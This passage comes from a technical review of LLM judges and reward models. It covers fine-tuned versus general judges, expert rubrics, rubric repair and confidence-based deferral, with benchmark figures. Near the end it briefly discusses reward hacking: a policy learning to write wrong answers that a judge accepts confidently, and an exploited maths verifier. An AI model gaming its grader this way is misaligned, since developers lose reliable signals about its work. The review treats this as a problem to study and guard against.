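The top two rows account for nearly three-quarters of the overall margin. The Skywork model usually preferred an unsupported answer to an honest refusal, and a longer answer to a concise one. RAGferee's advantage therefore came mostly from learning the conventions of the task, which may be why so few examples were enough. With 1,000 pairs, the RAGferee models already beat every earlier model in the comparison. When Coman and colleagues left the documents out of training, the models scored only 52 to 57 percent.

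The advantage over prompted general judges is less clear. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3 percent, but it had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, which random guessing does 25 percent of the time. A scoring model rates each answer separately, so random scores would be right 50 percent of the time. Coman and colleagues also trained models to write verdicts and tested them under o1's rule. The best scored 53.9 percent, slightly below o1, which is now an old model.

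On RAG-RewardBench, another benchmark for the same kind of task, the RAGferee models scored 59 to 63 percent, while general reward models scored 67 to 74 percent. Coman and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark, because removing its documents lowered the general models' scores by only about 4 points and raised the RAGferee models' scores. Their argument is reasonable, but a developer with only one of these benchmarks could have chosen the wrong evaluator. The team also didn't compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments or use the evaluators to train a policy.

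### Judges that stopped following instructions

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, showed how narrow a fine-tuned judge can become. They took four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested each on the others' test sets. Each did well in the format it had learned, sometimes better than GPT-4. Prometheus, which had learned to grade single answers, had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels in its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. (An earlier version of GPT-4 had written those labels, so the test partly measured imitation.)

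The judges did much worse in formats they were not trained for. When Prometheus had to choose between two answers, it matched the labels on one test set only 25 percent of the time. Grading each answer separately and comparing the grades raised agreement to 54 percent, while GPT-4 reached 84 percent. JudgeLM, which had learned to compare pairs, had a correlation of 0.40 on Prometheus's test set.

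The judges had also partly lost the ability to follow instructions. Two performed about the same whether or not the prompt named the quality to assess, such as factual accuracy. Two others still gave the verdict first when the prompt asked for reasoning first. On misleading pairs, where the wrong answer was more polished, the four judges chose correctly 17 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 77 percent for GPT-4.

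The study concludes that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers, which sort inputs into the categories they saw in training. To test this, the team trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size of the smaller judges, on the same data. It nearly matched the full language models on three of the four test sets. On Prometheus's test set, the predictions of DeBERTa and two trained language models correlated with each other at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. The training data evidently shaped their verdicts more than the type of model did.

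Huang and colleagues still found a use for these judges. When they sent GPT-4 the half of cases where JudgeLM was least confident, average accuracy across four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5 percent. This was close to GPT-4's 78.9 percent, at half the cost.

GPT-4 was probably much larger than the four judges, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from fine-tuning and how much from size. Comparing a fine-tuned judge with its own base model isolates the effect of fine-tuning better, and in such comparisons fine-tuning often helps. Feng and colleagues found that M-Prometheus, a 3-billion-parameter judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.5 percent of easy pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 53.0 percent for its base model. Its verdicts were more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

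### Safety filters with unfamiliar criteria

Narrowness was still a problem in a test published in March 2026. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared five specialised models with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size to most of them. Four were safety filters, trained to flag harmful text, and the fifth was Prometheus 2, a judge that is supposed to accept custom criteria. The test data covered harmful behaviour, illegal activity, personal information, brand damage, malicious code and jailbreaks. It also included two tests of correctness that only Prometheus 2 could attempt.

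All five did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B with a basic prompt. The two ShieldGemma filters performed close to random guessing, and Llama Guard 3 did poorly on brand damage, which is a commercial concern rather than a standard safety category. Prometheus 2 beat Qwen2.5 7B only on personal information.

Granite Guardian, the best of the filters, beat the general model in four of the six categories it was built for, so its specialised training had helped with much of its intended work. The filters were not designed to accept new instructions, and Prometheus 2 had to give yes-or-no verdicts, which it hadn't been trained to do. The test sets were also small, with 34 to 113 items each, and a single person labelled them.

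A filter like Granite Guardian might work well for a company that only wants to flag generally harmful text, but it may miss violations of the company's own rules, such as a ban on recommending competitors.

### Training for breadth

Developers have tried to avoid this narrowness by training judges on more varied data. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) combined existing judging data with answers to knowledge tests, pairs of answers in contrasting styles, and instructions unrelated to judging. They also varied the wording of the judging prompts. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write new judgments and kept those that matched the known labels.

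The variety seems to have preserved CompassJudger-2's ability to follow instructions. It scored 74.5 percent on IFEval, a test of that ability, compared with 73.2 percent for the base model with 7 billion parameters. Two earlier judges of the same size scored 54.9 and 44.2 percent.

CompassJudger-2 also judged well for its size. It averaged 72.1 percent on four judging benchmarks, compared with 57.3 percent for its base model and 71.9 percent for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. But two-thirds of the gain over the base model came from JudgeBench, where the base model scored only 23 percent. When another team tested both models on JudgeBench, the base model scored 57.7 percent and CompassJudger-2 scored 63.4 percent. That team counted only outputs with a readable verdict, so much of the original gain may have come from learning the required format. The 32-billion-parameter version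 gained only 2.5 points over its base model, which suggests that stronger models benefit less from this training.

That second set of results comes from *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared specialised judges on four benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, with a general reasoning model in the top row.

| Judge | JudgeBench (%) | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | PPE (%) |
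|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (general) | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 55.8 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| JudgePanel 14B | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |
| JudgePanel 14B, adapted | 77.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 46.7 |

The specialised judges score almost the same on RewardBench, an older test that many developers have used. ArmoRM is only two points behind models nearly nine times its size. But on JudgeBench it falls ten points behind Skywork-Critic. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, the general model beats all four earlier specialised judges in the table by about ten points or more. A developer who chose a judge by its RewardBench score could easily pick a weak one.

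JudgePanel does well on all four. Qian and colleagues had several models discuss pairs of chatbot answers and kept the discussions whose verdict matched a human label. They trained one model to write such a discussion by itself, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The training raised the base model's score by 5 points on RewardBench and 15 on RM-Bench.

As the last row of the table shows, further training on 200 to 500 labelled examples for each benchmark added between 1.1 and 3.5 points. Specialising a broad judge this way takes little labelled data. But the examples came from datasets related to the benchmarks, so the gains could differ in a field such as law, where the judge may lack the necessary knowledge.

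### Legal training compared with a reference answer

*LegalRewardBench* compares prompted general models with fine-tuned reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, chose the better answer 86.9 percent of the time, while the best fine-tuned reward model reached 78.3 percent. But that reward model had only 8 billion parameters, and it beat Qwen3-8B, a prompted general model of the same size, by 2.6 points. Size therefore explains at least part of Claude's lead.

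None of those reward models had been trained specifically for law, so Huang and colleagues trained their own on up to 39,000 legal pairs. The table shows how often each version chose correctly.

| Method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Prompt with a reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Trained to write verdicts, 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Trained to write verdicts, 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |
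| Trained to give scores, 6,000 pairs | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Trained to give scores, 39,000 pairs | 73.0 | 72.6 |

Training improved Qwen3-8B by 3.3 points at best and made it less accurate at worst, while giving the untrained model a reference answer improved it by 6.6 points. Training helped the older Qwen2.5-7B more, and its best trained version beat the untrained model prompted with a reference answer. That version was still less accurate than Qwen3-8B with no training and no reference. By the time a team has collected its pairs and trained a judge, a newer general model may already be better.

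Giving Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer also raised its accuracy to 91.8 percent. A dedicated evaluator may not be able to do much better, since two annotators who checked a small sample agreed on 83.9 percent of the pairs that neither called a tie.

The benchmark may favour general judges. The team that built it used a proprietary model to score answers to open-ended questions, and kept only pairs where a human annotator agreed with the preference. This could have removed cases that such models get wrong. Still, the evaluators ranked in largely the same order when they had to choose the best of four answers to questions from two other legal benchmarks. Answers picked at random would score 51.0 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for those chosen by Claude Opus 4.5 and 50.9 percent for those chosen by an older Skywork reward model. Only 50 questions came from each benchmark, so small differences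 mean little.

### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

A dedicated evaluator can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this using difficult maths problems with known answers. The study divided models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 percent. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a judge had to choose the right one whichever order they were shown in.

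They trained three base models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods for each. The table gives the range across the nine resulting judges.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers, grading newer ones instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Retraining on newer answers, then grading newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Using the retrained judge on older answers instead of the original judge | −3.3 to +2.1 |

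All nine judges did worse on the newer answers, and retraining helped all nine. Judges that had only learned to copy correct judgments gained at most 2 points, while those that also learned from incorrect judgments gained at least 4. Retraining only slightly reduced accuracy on older answers, so a developer can usually replace the old judge instead of keeping both.

Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers achieved most or all of the gain from retraining from scratch for two of the three base models, and about half for the third.

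Unfamiliar questions were a bigger problem than newer answers for many of the judges. Singh and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on answers to unseen questions than on new answers to training questions. It was higher in only one of the 18 comparisons, by 0.6 points. The judges may have learned the right answers to their training questions, which would help them much as a reference answer would.

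When the judge is used as a reward, this weakness is partly avoidable, because the developer usually knows which questions the policy will train on and can include them in the judge's training data. The fall in accuracy on newer answers is harder to avoid, because the policy improves during training. Singh and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it isn't clear how quickly a judge would lose accuracy.

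### A medical reward model with a safety veto

Specialised training is easier to justify in medicine, because one dangerous recommendation can outweigh everything else in an answer. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model around this idea in *ProMedical*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each medical question. Medical professionals corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics served as examples for the next round. In a strict expert review, 96.4 percent of the rubrics passed. GPT-4.1 then labelled answers against the criteria and agreed with experts 93.2 percent of the time.

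The reward model reads one criterion along with the answer, so a pair of answers with ten criteria provides ten training examples. This keeps some of the flexibility of a prompted judge, since the developer can supply different criteria for each question. The criteria cover basic medical quality, extra merits such as empathy, and safety violations. The reward is

reward = (quality + bonus for extra merits, up to a cap) − penalty × number of safety violations

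The penalty is at least as large as the cap. If both are 1.2, an answer that earns the full 1.2 but includes one dangerous instruction scores 0, while a safe answer that meets half the quality criteria scores 0.5. In an ordinary weighted rubric, the dangerous answer could still score higher.

Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with this reward model and GRPO. They report gains of 22.3 percent in overall accuracy and 21.7 percent in safety on their own benchmark of 795 cases labelled by licensed physicians. The benchmark's rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics, which gives the policy an advantage. But the policy also performed comparably to leading models on UltraMedical, a separate medical benchmark.

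A developer could apply the same veto formula to a general judge's verdicts instead of a dedicated evaluator's. In either case, the veto protects patients only if the evaluator detects the dangerous instruction.

### When a dedicated evaluator is worth the cost

For a single training run, the savings on judge calls rarely justify the cost of expert labels. Grading every answer in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's final stage would take about 870,000 judge calls. At $0.0023 each, the price of an open-weight judge in *RankJudge*, the calls would cost about $2,000, or $20,000 with a separate call for each of ten criteria. Paying oncologists $500 an hour to label 4,000 pairs, at ten minutes each, would cost about $333,000.

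Labels from a model cost far less, but an evaluator trained on them learns that model's errors. At a much higher volume, such as a million answers a day, a company would spend about $840,000 a year on the same judge, so the savings from using a small dedicated evaluator could cover the cost of its labels within months.

At lower volumes, expert labels can be worth the price if mistakes are serious and a general judge keeps making them even with a good rubric or reference answer. Before collecting thousands of labels, the developer should measure how often the strongest general judge available still makes these mistakes with such help. In the Chinese legal tests, this check would have shown that giving Qwen3-8B a reference answer was a better investment than training it.

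The task also has to stay the same long enough to justify building a dedicated evaluator. Translation suits evaluators such as MetricX-25 because researchers have collected human ratings for years and the basic standard of a good translation changes slowly. Tax advice is less suitable because a new law can suddenly make some of the training labels wrong.

Even an accurate dedicated evaluator may be a poor reward, as the exploited maths verifier showed. Developers therefore also need to budget for expert checks during training and for new labels as the policy's answers change.

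## Adding expert rubrics and deferral to a general judge

Experts can write criteria for a general judge to apply, and a deferral rule can send cases the judge would probably get wrong to a stronger judge or a person. Neither method requires training the judge, so both work with models that a developer can only access through another company's API.

### Turning a physician's advice into criteria

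A rubric replaces a broad question, such as whether an answer is good legal advice, with narrow ones, such as whether the answer says that a part-payment restarts the limitation period.

In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They collected 2,756 medical cases from online communities where verified physicians had given advice. A small language model turned each physician's advice into yes-or-no criteria, about six per case, weighted from −10 to 10. In one example, an answer earns 10 points for identifying norovirus as the likely cause and loses points for suggesting antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

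GPT-4.1 graded answers to 50 of the cases twice, once with the rubric and once by rating overall quality. Its scores correlated with the average score of two physicians at 0.54 with the rubric and 0.26 without. Without the rubric, it tended to score too high and missed critical errors such as an overlooked contraindication. The sample is small, so the margins of error are wide (roughly 0.31 to 0.71 with the rubric and −0.02 to 0.50 without).

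The comparison also favours the rubric, because the physicians apparently scored the answers with the same criteria, so GPT-4.1 was doing the same task as the physicians only when it had the rubric. A fairer test would have compared GPT-4.1's grades from both conditions with physicians' own overall ratings.

The two physicians approved 96 and 91 percent of the criteria they checked. A case has about six criteria, so if the rejected criteria were spread at random, between 22 and 43 percent of the rubrics would contain at least one.

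Even a short addition to the judge's prompt can help. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, gave GPT-5.4 one extra sentence of criteria for each category of question, such as factuality or maths. This raised its accuracy at picking the best of four answers by 3.0 points at almost no cost. Averaging several scores for each answer raised accuracy by 9.8 points at five times the cost, perhaps partly because averages break ties between whole-number scores.

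### Recognising whether an answer meets a criterion

The judge still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and some criteria need specialist knowledge. It can check "Warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin" just by reading the answer, but checking "Identifies any dangerous drug interactions" requires knowledge of what the interactions are. Experts can write the necessary facts into a criterion only if they foresee what the answers will get wrong.

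Two studies differ on how closely GPT-4.1 matches experts when judging individual criteria. In *LiveMedBench*, its verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.76 with the physicians, who reached 0.89 with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which has expert-written rubrics for professional tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 0.80 with the experts, who reached 0.81 with each other. The gap may be smaller in *PRBench* because the experts' own criteria were clearer than those a small model extracted from forum posts for *LiveMedBench*, or the subjects may have differed in difficulty. The choice of judge also mattered, since Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the *PRBench* experts less often than GPT-4.1 did.

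Judges can also disagree about the same criterion. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked 931 criteria on answers from three AI research systems. They agreed on 78.5 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. Kappa tends to fall when most verdicts are the same, which may explain part of the drop. If the rest reflects real disagreement, a policy will become harder to grade consistently as it improves.

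Adding domain knowledge to rubrics can raise or lower agreement between judges, depending on the field. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that it raised agreement by 22 percent in education and 27 percent in academic work, but lowered it in more subjective fields. Agreement in this study is also weak evidence of accuracy, because giving judges the same rubric structure accounted for 62 percent of their total agreement.

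### Repairing rubrics before training

Experts can't write a rubric for every training question. *ProfBench* (2025) has only 80 tasks across chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. It explains that such collections stay small because each task takes a long time and qualified people are hard to recruit. Models therefore draft most training rubrics, as they did for *Rubrics as Rewards*, and those drafts have gaps.

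A judge can't apply a criterion that its rubric leaves out, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out in a study of legal work. According to that paper, models have more trouble ranking possible criteria than generating them. If so, lawyers may do better to choose from a long list of drafted criteria than to write new ones.

One way to find gaps in a rubric is to check whether a bad answer would pass. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, lists the expected errors for each task. If an answer with those errors would still meet all the mandatory criteria, the rubric is too easy.

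Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind rubric dropout) automate this test in *RubricArmor*. One model writes a deliberately flawed answer that should still satisfy the current rubric. A judge checks that the answer earns full marks, and a second check confirms that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

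To test the rubrics, the team used them to choose the better of two answers on nine sets of questions.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Drafted once, with no repair | 70.1 |
| Repaired from descriptions of possible flaws | 71.7 |
| Repaired from example answers that weren't deliberately flawed | 72.8 |
| Best competing method | 74.0 |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1 |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped only a little. Most of the gain required an actual bad answer that had earned full marks under the rubric. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the method mainly improved existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

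The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were tiny. For the strongest policy, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark was 42.4 percent with RubricArmor and 42.2 percent with the best competing method. GPT-4.1 judged these tests, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

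For specialised work, the main weakness is that the same general model drafted the rubric, wrote the flawed answers and confirmed the flaws. If the model hasn't learned that a part-payment restarts the limitation period, it probably won't produce an answer designed to omit that rule. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model's errors can enter the rubric. A developer could have experts confirm the flaws instead, which would take less of their time than writing the rubrics.

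Experts may disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, warns that the cause may be unclear wording or a divided profession. Rewriting the criterion fixes unclear wording, but if the profession is divided, it hides the disagreement.

A rubric can also be clear on every point without settling the overall verdict. If one answer is more accurate and another is safer, and the rubric doesn't say which matters more, the judge has to rely on its own priorities. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) treats deferral as a possible response to such cases. It also notes that a verdict can follow the stated rules and still differ from that of the person the judge is meant to represent.

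### Accepting only confident verdicts

Deferral is older than language-model judges. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a model that either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, and is trained to optimise the combined system. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains one function to predict and another to decide whether the model or the expert should handle the case.

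Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply the idea to judges that compare pairs of answers. Their method leaves the judges untrained and works as follows:

1. The judge chooses an answer and gives the choice a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. People label a few hundred pairs, and the judge grades the same pairs.
3. The developer starts with a very high confidence threshold, counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with the human labels, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate.
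4. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds the tolerated error rate.
5. On new pairs, the system accepts verdicts that reach the threshold and passes the others to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

Suppose the developer tolerates errors in up to 10 percent of accepted verdicts. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 labelled pairs and gets 12 wrong, an error rate of 6 percent. The upper confidence limit on that rate is about 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge accepts 300 pairs and gets 27 wrong. The observed error rate of 9 percent is within the tolerance, but its upper limit is about 11.5 percent, so the developer keeps the higher threshold.

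These limits use a 90 percent confidence level, which means that if developers repeated the whole procedure with fresh labels, at least 90 percent of the thresholds they chose would keep the true error rate among accepted verdicts within the tolerated 10 percent.

Jung and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations, aiming for 85 percent agreement with people. GPT-4 agreed about 78 percent of the time when it judged every pair. A sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted 63.2 percent of pairs and met the target in 91.0 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5 percent of the accepted verdicts. GPT-4 alone, with its threshold set from the observed error rate without the upper limit, met the target in only 54.4 percent of splits, and GPT-3.5 alone, with its threshold set the same way, met it in 57.2 percent.

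The guarantee doesn't depend on an accurate confidence score, but a poor score leaves few verdicts above the threshold. When GPT-4 stated its own confidence on one dataset, the AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.55, barely better than chance. Jung and colleagues raised it to 0.72 by having the model imitate five annotators. They put examples of one annotator's choices in each prompt and averaged the resulting probabilities. This takes five calls per judge. A version with one call still accepted 60.9 percent of the chatbot pairs and cost about a third less than having GPT-4 judge everything.

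Stated confidence is still unreliable in newer models. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the legal holding that fitted a case, or abstain if none did. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60 percent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Rejecting choices with confidence below 0.90 greatly reduced the errors, but a developer needs labelled cases to find such a threshold. The study tested the model on answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge model without the relevant legal knowledge could be just as confident.

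A stricter threshold doesn't always improve the accepted verdicts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. Accepting only verdicts with a clear majority raised kappa from 0.14 to 0.29 and kept 49 percent of cases. Requiring unanimity kept 25 percent and gave a kappa of 0.27. The paper calls the result exploratory because it tried several thresholds, and the margins of error overlap.

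### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90 percent of the time. Moving from everyday chat to tax law would be a much larger shift. *SCOPE* (2026), which offers a similar guarantee with a different confidence measure, cites evidence that judges' confidence is sensitive to such shifts.

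The guarantee is also for agreement with whoever supplied the labels. If lay people labelled the calibration pairs, a threshold can ensure 90 percent agreement with them while the judge still misses errors a specialist would notice.

Even with specialists' labels, the error rate is an average over all accepted verdicts, so a system can meet an overall error limit while getting every verdict on a rare disease wrong. Suppose it accepts 950 verdicts on common conditions and 50 on a rare disease. If 5 percent of the first group and all of the second are wrong, the overall error rate is 9.75 percent, which is within a 10 percent limit.

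Deferral may miss such cases because it works best when the judge's uncertainty reflects a real difficulty. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot data, human agreement averaged 81.5 percent on pairs the system declined to judge and 90.2 percent on those it judged, so the system tended to decline pairs on which people disagreed more. But if a judge has never learned about a drug interaction, all five simulated annotators may miss it with high confidence.

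### Choosing where to send a case

A simple confidence rule sends every uncertain case to the next judge. Zhu and colleagues instead choose judges by what they add to the ones already in use. Using labelled cases, their method adds the judge that most reduces the panel's error after accounting for that judge's cost, and stops when no remaining judge helps enough. It then repeats the search within each declared type of case. A judge that helps with only one type becomes a specialist and sees only those cases. On LLMBar, their selective panel did better than all seven judges together.

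The system must identify the type of case before it calls the specialist. It can use a document's jurisdiction, a classifier's output or a disagreement between earlier judges, but not an expert's label, because new cases won't have one.

The team added four exact copies of one judge to check that the method ignores redundant judges. The selective panel didn't change, but a panel that weighted all judges by reliability became considerably less accurate because it counted the copied judge several times.

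The choice of specialists was less stable. The most common pairings of a judge with a type of LLMBar case appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. With a stricter rule for adding judges, the panel used two calls per case instead of about 3.5, and accuracy rose from 73.3 to 74.4 percent. The looser rule had probably added some judges because of noise in the labelled sample.

These specialists were also general models such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, which happened to help with particular kinds of misleading answers. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the method would correctly send a legal question to a legal evaluator.

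Another problem with training separate specialists is that each one learns from only part of the data. *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral* (2026) split 99,952 examples among eight specialised judges, which lowered accuracy by 10.05 points. Starting all eight from a shared trained judge recovered most of the loss. With learned deferral, accuracy reached 89.40 percent, compared with 84.75 percent for the largest judge alone, or about 30 percent fewer errors. Each specialist covered a family of criteria rather than a profession, so the results don't show how well the approach would work with separate judges for law and medicine.

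A learned deferral rule can also ignore a specialist that is seldom needed. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared six training methods on a task where the best policy would defer 15 percent of cases. Three methods almost always chose the specialist when it was needed, and had 87.5 percent accuracy. Two others never used the specialist but still had 84.3 and 85.2 percent accuracy, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the failure.

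With fixed rules, a system doesn't have to learn when to defer, at least for obvious errors. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, flags suspicious scores, such as points for an empty output, and sends them to a judge from another model family. The second judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the first judge's reasons. If the evidence doesn't support the score, the system changes it to zero. Such rules can catch empty or incomplete work with little extra work, but won't catch a well-written answer that cites the wrong law.

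### Deferral during training

In an evaluation, a system can leave difficult cases for experts to grade later, but a training run needs rewards at every step. If a judge deferred 37 percent of answers, as the system did with chatbot pairs, a step with 512 answers would leave about 190 ungraded, and a physician would need about 32 hours to grade them. Deferred cases in training therefore have to go to a stronger model, unless the developer drops them.

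Sending individual answers to another judge can distort GRPO. Suppose four equally good answers would each score 0.8, but the system defers one to a stronger, stricter judge that gives it 0.7. That answer gets an advantage of −1.73, while the others get +0.58. The developer can avoid this by having the stronger judge grade every answer to a question if any of them is deferred.

Dropping uncertain questions avoids unreliable rewards but leaves the policy with less training on the subjects that are hardest for the judge. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) suggests an intermediate option for choosing among several answers. The method first produces a shortlist that contains the best answer with high probability, then picks a single winner only when the evidence is strong enough. A developer could give all shortlisted answers the same reward, favouring them over the rest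 without relying on an uncertain choice between them.

The threshold can also become unreliable, because training changes the answers the judge evaluates. A policy may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts with high confidence, and the system would then stop deferring them. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to collect expert labels on the policy's latest answers and set the threshold again.
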